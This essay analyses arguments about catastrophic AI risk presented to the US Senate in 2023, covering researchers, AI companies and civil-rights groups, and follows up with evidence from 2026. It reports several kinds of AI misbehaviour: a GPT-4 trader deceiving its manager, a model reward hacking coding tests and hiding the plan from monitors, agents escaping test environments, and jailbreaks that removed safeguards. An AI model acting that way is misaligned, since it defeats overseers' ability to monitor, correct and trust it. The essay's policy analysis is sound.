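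Both explained how a program could hurt people. Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and hire people. Bengio asked readers to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He thought it would be hard to guarantee that it could not copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, pay people to run errands, or design a biological weapon. This is a fair reason for precaution, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the system is safe and does not show how likely any of these outcomes is.

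Bengio also described how people could lose control of AI without it rebelling. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, companies and governments may let it make more of their decisions to keep up with rivals who do the same. Checking those decisions takes time and money, so oversight shrinks. Eventually AI would run important parts of society, with few people able to question it. This scenario depends on ordinary competition, so a reader who finds a scheming machine far-fetched could still find it plausible.

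The safety researchers gave the least argument for the step from losing control to extinction. Bourgon relied on the analogy that over the last 10,000 years humans have driven many other species extinct without any hostility towards them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. Russell referred senators to books on AI safety, including one by Tegmark. The analogy explains how indifference could be enough to kill, but it does not show that a powerful AI would want something incompatible with human survival. The case for that depends on the claim that nobody can reliably choose the AI's goals.

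### How far they differed

Bengio wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one," but conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. At the July hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100." He did not say how likely he thought a rogue AI was without that regulation.

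Russell concluded in December that moving towards AGI with current levels of safety and understanding "presents an unacceptable risk." In July he had written, a little more cautiously, that it was "likely to lead to unacceptable risk." Neither statement is a forecast, since Russell could hold his view while thinking extinction improbable, just as people find a small chance of a nuclear meltdown unacceptable.

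Bourgon made the strongest claim, that human extinction is "the most likely outcome" of developing smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He hoped that a large research effort, plausibly lasting generations, would eventually solve alignment, and he wrote that the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential threat. He differed from Bengio mainly in his confidence that an unaligned system would lead to disaster.

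At the October forum on innovation, Tegmark argued that the country could have innovation without superintelligence. He sorted AI into narrow tools, general systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" superintelligence that far exceeds people at almost everything. The first two, he wrote, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. He also wrote that people "by definition" cannot understand or control a superintelligence, and his argument relies heavily on that definition. Bourgon and Bengio, by contrast, treated control as a research problem that somebody might solve. Tegmark's statement offered little to persuade a senator who doubted that superintelligence must be uncontrollable.

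Tegmark also blamed competition and the pursuit of profit for pushing companies towards ever more powerful systems, which was Harris's main theme. After the first forum, in Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* (2023), Harris said that once one company releases a new capability, the others have to follow. His example was software that can copy a person's voice from three seconds of audio and then call their bank or grandmother. When asked whether AI threatened humanity, he answered "Yes." His remarks explain why companies might cut corners, but not how a machine would escape control.

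### Present harms and the concentration of power

None of the four writers dismissed the damage that AI was already doing, though they gave it very different amounts of space. Russell's July testimony has long passages on discrimination, manipulation by social media, fake news and lost jobs. It also mentions two lawyers whom a court had fined for submitting precedents that ChatGPT had made up. In December he introduced his section on control by saying that he did not want anyone to neglect existing harms. Bourgon gave them one paragraph, in which he wrote that image generators were threatening the survival of his wife's digital graphics business.

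Bengio went further and treated some present harms as early cases of the same problem. In his terms, a face-recognition system that works badly for Black people, or a loan program that is biased against people of color, is misaligned if its designers did not intend that result. This is a good argument that developers cannot reliably get what they want, but a weaker one that systems will resist correction, since a biased loan program does nothing to stop a bank from replacing it.

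His December statement also described a danger that would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely. A person, company or government in control of a very capable AI could use it to gain economic, political or military dominance. He said democratic institutions are all about preventing such a concentration of power.

Releasing the most capable models for anyone to download would spread power more widely, but it would also make them available to terrorists and make a loss of control more likely. Keeping one dominant system closed would put everyone at risk if its owner became authoritarian or lost control of it. Bengio therefore proposed several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in different democracies, which would share information so that the others could help defend people if one laboratory's system went wrong. At the July hearing, he said several countries should take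 part in case one of their governments stopped being democratic.

### What the evidence of 2023 supported

The best-supported claim was that nobody understood trained networks. There were hundreds of papers on the inner workings of language models, as Russell noted, but still no general explanation of how the models worked.

There was also direct evidence that safeguards failed. Bengio cited researchers who had removed the protections from Llama 2, an openly available Meta model, with little effort and a few hundred dollars. This and the string of characters that unlocked ChatGPT showed that developers could not enforce their limits. In both cases, though, a person deliberately attacked the system, so these are examples of possible misuse rather than of a model pursuing its own goal.

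Bengio's statement links to a better example. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. The simulation was designed to tempt the model, so it showed that a model could deceive its users strategically, but not that models commonly did.

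Progress had been fast. Bengio recalled that in 2019 the most advanced language model could not reliably count to ten. The claim that AI would keep improving until it reached human level was an extrapolation, and all of them presented it as uncertain. They also disagreed about how close AI was to acting by itself. Russell described Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 carry out tasks in many steps, as a fully autonomous system. At the same hearing, Dario Amodei said that such systems were "not particularly effective" yet, though he found the direction concerning.

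Almost no observations supported the later steps of the argument, the claims about AI resisting shutdown, seizing the source of its reward and causing extinction. Bengio cited theoretical results showing that a capable enough system trained with rewards would take control of those rewards. These results depend on assumptions about how a future system would reason, and no system in 2023 was capable enough to test them.

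### How the claims stand in 2026

Russell's list of weaknesses is out of date, and the short end of Bengio's range now looks more reasonable. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

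The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up its own development at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to three times as fast. AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

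Bengio's worrying case of five years runs until July 2028, so it has not failed yet. Russell's prediction that scaling alone would not produce AGI is hard to test, because developers also gave models far more training by trial and error, which helped them reason at length and work through long tasks. These abilities are close to the ones he had said were missing, and he warned in 2023 that many groups were trying to develop them.

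Researchers have since documented the milder kind of reward hacking many times. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by exploiting flaws in them instead of writing working programs. Its written reasoning often included the plan explicitly. This behavior fits the start of Bengio's third route, but it falls far short of taking control of the people who set the tests.

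The OpenAI researchers then penalized the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed the plan. This makes it harder to monitor a system by reading its reasoning, whether or not the model had anything like a wish to deceive.

Evidence has also come from outside planned experiments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In 2023, Russell had listed breaking into other computers among a few behaviors so plainly unacceptable that any system showing them should come off the market. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, described a "wave of misalignment incidents" and noted that both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. These incidents support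 the claim that developers cannot reliably keep capable agents within the limits they set, but they do not by themselves show that an agent wanted to survive or to take power from people.

Companies now publish detailed arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, then lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence of safety. Another is that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. According to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low."

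METR's view moved in the same direction. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior by one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. In October, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

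This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless reached a conclusion close to Bourgon's. Three years earlier, he had written to the Senate that existing systems posed no existential threat but that more capable ones might. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the case for their safety weakens as they become more capable, unless alignment or safeguards also improve.

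It is unclear how much time that leaves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent," with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The most extreme steps of the 2023 argument are still extrapolations, but the systems they concern are less hypothetical than when the senators first heard about them.

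## The AI companies' case: dangerous capabilities and government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were building the kind of system that Bengio and Russell warned about, and their executives also told Congress that it could do enormous harm. Anthropic's executives made the fuller argument. They expected people to misuse AI before anyone lost control of it, and they wanted companies to keep developing it while testing each new model for dangerous abilities.

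### Altman's testimony in May

Sam Altman's written testimony for the May 16 hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), did not mention extinction, although he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. He wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks." He came closest to discussing catastrophe when he said the company was working on tests for abilities that could seriously destabilize public safety and national security. He was blunter in person. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023), he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

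Much of his text describes precautions. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. In a practice known as red teaming, outside experts tried to make the model produce harmful material, including information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

Altman also defended what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually to larger groups and learning from what goes wrong. He argued that no company can foresee every abuse, and that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems. This approach works for mistakes that a company can correct afterwards, but is harder to defend for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. In July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Dario Amodei of Anthropic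 said that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without deploying it broadly, "which is what creates the risk."

Altman proposed licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, but by May 2025 he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Why Anthropic was building what it feared

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked why he would develop AI at all if he believed its risks were so severe. He answered that AI could bring great benefits, such as faster progress against cancer, and that if Americans gave it up, adversaries would have it instead. He also argued that protection against powerful AI often requires powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques and to see dangers coming.

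Russell questioned the claim about adversaries at the July 25 hearing. He had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier, and he told senators that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese developers were mostly building copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals, although they clearly intended to lead. If he was right, the United States had more room to slow down in 2023 than Amodei had implied.

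In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, prepared for the December forum, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2023) wrote that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers who worked on weaker models could miss them. He acknowledged a "difficult trade-off," because safety research could also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. He described this as a balancing act that Anthropic had to manage, but he did not give senators a way to tell whether the company was managing it well.

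### Three periods of risk

Amodei's forecast rested on the speed of progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective computing power behind the largest models was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year. He concluded that Congress should write policy for the technology of two or three years later. He then sorted the risks by when he expected them:

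- **Short term.** Problems that AI was already causing or soon would, such as bias, loss of privacy, copyright disputes and misinformation.
- **Medium term, in two to three years.** Systems good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all with biology.
- **Long term.** Systems that act with more autonomy and become hard to control, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

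Amodei wanted senators to concentrate on the medium term. He considered the long-term risks "at least potentially real," but thought they were too abstract and distant to make policy about directly. He wrote that it might be better to work on nearer dangers as practice.

This is the main difference between Amodei's case and the researchers'. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon asked senators to accept that developers might fail to control an AI system's goals, and that the system might then resist correction. Amodei's biological attack scenario required only a knowledgeable model and a person who wanted to kill. A senator could find that plausible while dismissing rogue machines as science fiction. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) shows that the biological threat was the part of the hearing that attracted attention.

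Dealing with misuse, the nearer danger, can only partly prepare people for loss of control. Experts test for misuse by trying to get as much dangerous help out of a model as they can. Testing for loss of control also requires finding out what the model would do when left to itself, which a model that can deceive people might hide. The second danger may also follow soon after the first. Amodei told Blumenthal that truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away, but "might not be a whole lot more than that."

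### The study with biosecurity experts

The evidence for the medium-term warning came from six months of work by Anthropic and outside specialists. They studied whether AI could supply the hard steps in making a biological weapon, which require expertise not found in textbooks or on Google. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, the experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model. They used a version without the public product's monitoring and learned to get around the model's refusals.

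Amodei reported that existing models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably." Anthropic added that models rarely gave expert-level answers in most areas it studied but often did in others, and that larger models did better. It judged that AI would probably help an attacker only a little more than the internet alone, but that this advantage was growing quickly.

Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm Anthropic approached to do this kind of testing, gave senators more detail in December. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, explained that his staff wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes.

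His team also compared the current models with versions that simulated those of several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen of the questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that by the following year models might give real help. The comparison is the best support for Amodei's forecast because it measured a trend instead of a single model, though it covered only a short period.

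A model's ability to answer questions does not show that its answers would help anyone carry out an attack. Casagrande described an early test of this, run by the RAND Corporation with Gryphon's help. Teams planned an attack on paper, some with a frontier model and the internet, others with the internet alone. The teams with AI did better on operations but not significantly better on the science. Only a few teams took part, and Casagrande told senators that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment. Specialists outside the companies were also unsure. In a report on a meeting held a week before the forum, the Center for Health Security (2023) called AI's effect on the barriers to making biological weapons "still unclear."

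Amodei was more definite about the future. He wrote that extrapolating from existing systems suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards. When Hawley asked for final recommendations, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "maybe even some chance of 2024." Anthropic understandably kept the details secret, but Amodei offered senators private briefings. Because the public had to take much of the evidence on trust from a company with a commercial stake in the subject, Anthropic was open to its critics' charge of self-interest.

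### Supply chains, tests and measurement

Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the finished models stored on company servers. He told Hawley that controls have more effect at these points because production has more bottlenecks there than in software. He also wanted developers of frontier models to meet strict cybersecurity standards, since a thief who copied a model would get its abilities without paying to train it. When Hawley raised the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many chips are made, Amodei replied that moving factories to the United States might take five to seven years, and he expected the dangerous uses of AI sooner than that.

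Amodei's central proposal was that new and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. Outside organizations and government security experts would take part. Tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse would come first, but the same system could check for bias, threats to privacy, or a model's ability to escape control. Four days before the hearing, seven companies had promised the White House some testing, but Amodei wanted a law that would make the tests mandatory and require models to pass them.

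Amodei accepted that this could be expensive for companies like his. He wrote that because AI was so hard to control, rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development," and that this might be necessary. The Future of Life Institute had asked companies in its letter to stop for six months regardless of their test results. Under Amodei's plan, a company would stop only if its model failed its tests, so the plan's effectiveness would depend on the quality of those tests.

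That quality was poor in 2023, as he readily admitted. His remaining recommendation was to fund the science of measuring AI, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards. Without good measurement, he told Blumenthal, regulation would be "a rubber stamp." He predicted that testers would at some point, perhaps more than once, approve a model that turned out to be unsafe, and he agreed that government should be able to recall such a model.

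A recall might come too late to prevent a biological attack, and it would be useless against a model already available for anyone to download. Amodei thought the open models of 2023 posed limited risks, but he warned that larger ones were heading down "a very dangerous path" because their developers could not monitor users, cut off access or change the model after release.

The three witnesses agreed on much, including recalls and a duty to report serious incidents. Russell and Amodei differed on how much proof of safety to demand. Russell preferred mathematical guarantees to "best-effort" ones, and wanted government to require provably safe AI once researchers had developed it. Under Amodei's tests, a company could proceed if experts looked hard for dangerous behavior and found none.

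### The policies that Kaplan and Mądry presented

By December, both companies could describe their own internal rules. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. Kaplan explained that it sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models that could do more harm need stricter security and stricter proof of safety. The policy covers both deliberate misuse and models that cause destruction by acting against their designers' intentions.

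The policy implied that Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Kaplan saw this as a useful incentive, because solving the safety problem would allow the company to continue. He hoped other developers would adopt similar rules and compete to meet them, and that governments could use the policies as a prototype for regulation.

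Kaplan also described research on loss of control. In one project, researchers would deliberately train traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, to study how the traits change with model size. In another, they would reward a model for following a good process, not just for reaching the right result. Rewarding results can go wrong, as it did with the coding model in OpenAI's 2025 study, which learned to exploit flaws in its tests.

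Kaplan's tone was reassuring. He wrote twice that existing systems posed no "imminent concern," and acknowledged that making AI safe might turn out to be easy. Parts of his text closely follow Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a March essay that compared the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and added, "but we aren’t confident it will go well." Kaplan kept the comparison but left out those words. He was less restrained two years later, when he said in *'Ultimate risk'* (Booth, 2025) that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful.

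OpenAI's rules were less developed. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI creates new team to assess AI risks* (2023) had reported the creation of OpenAI's Preparedness team only in late October. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) listed four subjects for the team: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that act autonomously. Other staff would look for dangers nobody had thought of.

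Mądry wanted to move the debate "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurements and forecasts. Senators heard about OpenAI's plan to set thresholds for changing how it secured, developed and released models, but the company was still writing the framework that would contain them. It published the 27-page document 12 days after the forum, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI had reassigned Mądry and was advertising for a new head of preparedness.

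Neither Kaplan nor Mądry asked senators for a particular law in his written statement, so they did not go as far as Altman and Amodei had earlier in the year.

### Bourgon's reply

In his *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) for the same forum, Bourgon named Anthropic's policy as an example of voluntary risk reduction and argued that it was not enough. He wrote that the soaring value of AI companies created a "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to keep building more capable models even when they posed severe risks. Even without that incentive, he added, voluntary processes were too new to prevent a catastrophe in the short term. He therefore argued that government should require safeguards.

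Bourgon argued that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 could discourage safety testing. It told developers to report the results of their safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any, so a company might prefer not to look for problems it would have to report. He wanted compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, and a government institute with the power to stop development if the results revealed a national security emergency.

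Blumenthal had made a similar criticism in July, when he called the companies' White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable." Amodei also said that private action was not enough, so he and Bourgon agreed that a law was needed. But Bourgon wanted no one to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, while Amodei would have let companies continue as long as their models passed the tests.

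Anthropic's policy did have a practical effect. The company ran trials to see how much its models helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the results contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard than its earlier models had needed. This counts against the idea that a company would simply ignore its own rules, but it is a weak test of Bourgon's argument. He doubted that a company would stop when stopping was the only safe choice, and Anthropic could meet the stricter standard and still release the model.

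### How the biology forecast turned out

Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted what models would be able to do if developers added no safeguards, so a lack of attacks would not prove him wrong. Experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI are better evidence.

Models advanced quickly on tests of knowledge. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Planning was less reliable at that point. Anthropic found in a small study that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help, but even the best plan made with it contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail in the real world.

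Zhang and colleagues then gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that many novices did not know how to use them well. Casagrande had suspected the same of the people in RAND's 2023 trial.

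Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, so this result is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's stricter protections work.

Work in a real laboratory gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

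Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

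The models were most useful for step-by-step instructions, but they often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences or materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, offers a likely explanation: a beginner's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge.

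Amodei had described the missing pieces mainly as specialized knowledge, and that part of his forecast held up well. He also expected AI to give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack. The laboratory trial found at most modest progress towards that among novices. It did not test experienced scientists, whom Casagrande also thought AI could help, and it used models from the beginning of the period Amodei's forecast covered. METR noted that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, so developers had to decide on safeguards for their next models without those results.

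## The civil-rights and labor case: begin with the harms of today

Amodei had asked senators to focus on dangers two or three years away. Civil-rights groups and unions wanted Congress to begin with what AI was already doing to job applicants, patients, voters and people the police suspected of crimes. Some of their leaders thought the risk of extinction was a poor guide to policy, some accepted part of the argument about it, and others did not mention it.

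Many of these groups sent Congress a joint letter between the first two forums. Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023) announced that the organization had joined 86 others in the letter, dated October 17. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," the groups wrote. Their examples included hiring software that created barriers for people with disabilities, and police arresting people, most of them Black, after facial-recognition software misidentified them. They asked Congress to center later forums and hearings on such harms and to draw on the knowledge of the affected communities.

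### Haven's case against putting doomsday first

Janet Haven gave the most developed version of the argument, at the December 6 forum on catastrophic risk. She ran Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of AI, and sat on the federal committee that advises the president on it. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) accepted that a doomsday scenario was a risk policymakers should take into account, but objected to letting it dominate their attention.

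Haven's main reason was that claims about hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable." Nothing that happens this year can disprove a warning that a future superintelligence will escape human control. Technology forecasts also become less certain the further ahead they extend. Haven saw no empirical evidence that justified focusing mainly on an uncontrollable superintelligence, or on a machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. She did not think safety engineers could usefully work on such scenarios.

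The words "by definition" go too far. Nobody can test in advance whether AI will kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead there, such as whether a model deceives its users. Haven praised researchers who had tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and biological weapons, because their work showed how a model might become an existential threat. It is easier to defend her narrower claim that the evidence of 2023 did not justify putting catastrophe first, since almost no observations then supported the last steps of the researchers' argument for catastrophic risk.

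Haven also compared AI with nuclear weapons. Politicians who worked to prevent a nuclear apocalypse in the last century had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, societies and the planet, but nobody had equivalent evidence about AI. The difference is real, but much of the nuclear evidence came from the destruction of two cities. A government that required the same kind of proof for AI could act only after a disaster, and could not act at all if the disaster were extinction.

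Haven argued that laws against present harms would also prepare the country for later ones. She wanted Congress to require rigorous testing, evaluation and reporting, and to keep a person involved in important decisions. If developers had to be open about their training data, for example, they and policymakers could work out what to exclude so that a model did not produce instructions for chemical weapons. A government that already had inspectors and reporting rules would be better able to notice a new danger.

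She added a right of refusal, the option not to use an AI system, or to stop using it, when tests show that it is unsafe or ineffective or that it violates people's rights. She had in mind systems that might arbitrarily deny someone housing or decent elder care, but she also called refusal "an irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about an existential threat.

This is the most persuasive part of her statement, because a senator could support it without deciding who was right about extinction. But the right of refusal does less against catastrophe than she implied. A housing agency can protect its tenants from a faulty screening tool by rejecting it, but it cannot protect them from a virus that someone designs with a model elsewhere, or from a developer who loses control of a system during training. Somebody would need the power to stop the developer, and Bourgon wanted to give that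 power to government.

### Whose values?

Haven pointed out that aligning a system with its developers' intentions leaves open whether those intentions are just. A system can be perfectly aligned with a malign government, or with a company that pursues profit at the expense of democracy.

Her example was social media. Russell had blamed a badly specified objective, but Haven thought the software could be serving its owners' goals perfectly well, and she blamed the lack of regulation. If she was right, better engineering would not have solved the problem.

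Haven also doubted that developers could align AI with "the best outcomes for humanity," because people want different things. She told senators to ask whose risks the field puts first, whose safety it protects and whose values it builds in. She wanted Congress to require developers to consult communities from a system's design to its retirement, and thought companies might sometimes have to put public input ahead of business interests.

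Bengio's warning about the concentration of power started from a similar point, since solving alignment would not settle who gives AI systems their orders. Haven's remedy, public consultation, could help decide what an AI system should do, but developers would still need a reliable way to make the system do it.

She also made a democratic argument for her order of priorities. Citing polls, she wrote that most Americans were concerned about AI in hiring, health care and privacy, and that lawmakers should address these concerns before unverifiable risks. The argument has some force in a legislature, although people who worry about hiring software may also worry about catastrophe.

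### Cummings and Bell on how harm could spread

Two other participants in the December 6 forum saw a closer connection between present harms and large-scale danger. One was Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, who thought the debate had overlooked trauma. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023), she asked how society could prepare for doomsday scenarios.

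She used the term "data trauma" for harm that passes between generations through historical records. A system that learns from records of past discrimination may deny services to the same communities, or help the authorities watch them. "Data sets do not have the luxury of historical amnesia," she wrote. She proposed bringing affected communities and a wider range of experts into audits, stress tests and impact assessments. But she did not describe a particular case or explain how an auditor would measure data trauma, so senators would have found the proposal hard to turn into law.

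Okezue Bell was president of Fidutam, a civil-society group with more than 1,500 members, many of them young. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a "false choice." The group accepted that artificial general intelligence could cause doomsday and thought this was becoming more plausible as computer hardware improved. It had put members of a Stanford alignment group on its AI task force, and it consulted Tegmark's Future of Life Institute about long-term safeguards.

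Bell nevertheless thought that the catastrophic-risk movement had done damage. Fidutam criticized effective altruism, a movement influential in AI safety that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Fidutam argued that wealthy supporters directed money and attention to existential risk, which left less for groups working on algorithmic injustice and could drown out the concerns of underrepresented communities.

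Bell told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball into existential, large-scale risks." Fidutam also warned about "digital sweatshops," where poorly paid people label data and moderate content for AI companies. The group wrote that if such practices and injustices continued, citizens and democracy could end up in "an existential state of collapse."

Bell warned of political collapse rather than human extinction, and gave few of the steps between the two. The warning most resembles Bengio's account of people gradually handing decisions to machines, which also doesn't require the machines to rebel. Fidutam's claim that solving problems such as biased policing will "invariably" help to align AI is too strong. A police department could fix or abandon a biased program without learning anything about how to control a far more capable system.

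### Three cases from civil-rights leaders

Civil-rights leaders described particular incidents at other sessions. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, attended the first forum and testified in public two weeks later. Wiley (2023), in *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Rules*, told senators about an entirely AI-generated video from that year's Chicago mayoral race. An X account called Chicago Lakefront News had posted the video, which falsely showed the candidate Paul Vallas saying that in his day a police officer could kill 17 or 18 civilians and "no one would bat an eye."

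Wiley supported a bill to require labels on political advertisements that use AI, and another to ban deceptive AI content about candidates. She also wanted people to be able to opt out of AI systems and reach a human. She had little faith in voluntary rules, because social media companies often failed to enforce the policies they already had. She said YouTube had left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

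Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, spoke at the forum on innovation, which Tegmark also attended. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Johnson (2023) gave the example of the FBI's fingerprint database, which many organizations use for background checks. It includes people police have arrested, but the FBI does not correct it when a court dismisses the case or exonerates the person. Black men are overrepresented in the database because police have arrested them disproportionately. An AI system trained on such records could repeat the bias while appearing neutral. Johnson asked for regular audits with outside verification and wrote that the last 40 years had shown that technology companies have little incentive to regulate themselves.

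Damon Hewitt led the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which sues over racial discrimination. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023), prepared for the elections forum, described a case his organization had taken to court. Before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl made 85,000 automated phone calls, largely to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. The recording falsely claimed that police would use mail voters' personal information to execute old warrants, credit card companies to collect debts, and health officials to force people to get vaccinated.

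The two men hired a voice actor for a few hundred dollars, spent about $1,000 on the calls, and chose their targets by zip code. Hewitt expected that, for the same money, someone with AI could pick out individual voters from commercial data, write messages in many languages, and imitate the voice of a public figure or even a relative.

The calls did not involve AI, so Hewitt was also forecasting. He predicted that AI would make an existing tactic cheaper and more effective. Bengio and Russell had to predict behavior that no AI system had yet shown, which requires more assumptions. But the two sides differ in degree, since both asked Congress to act before the worst version of a harm had happened.

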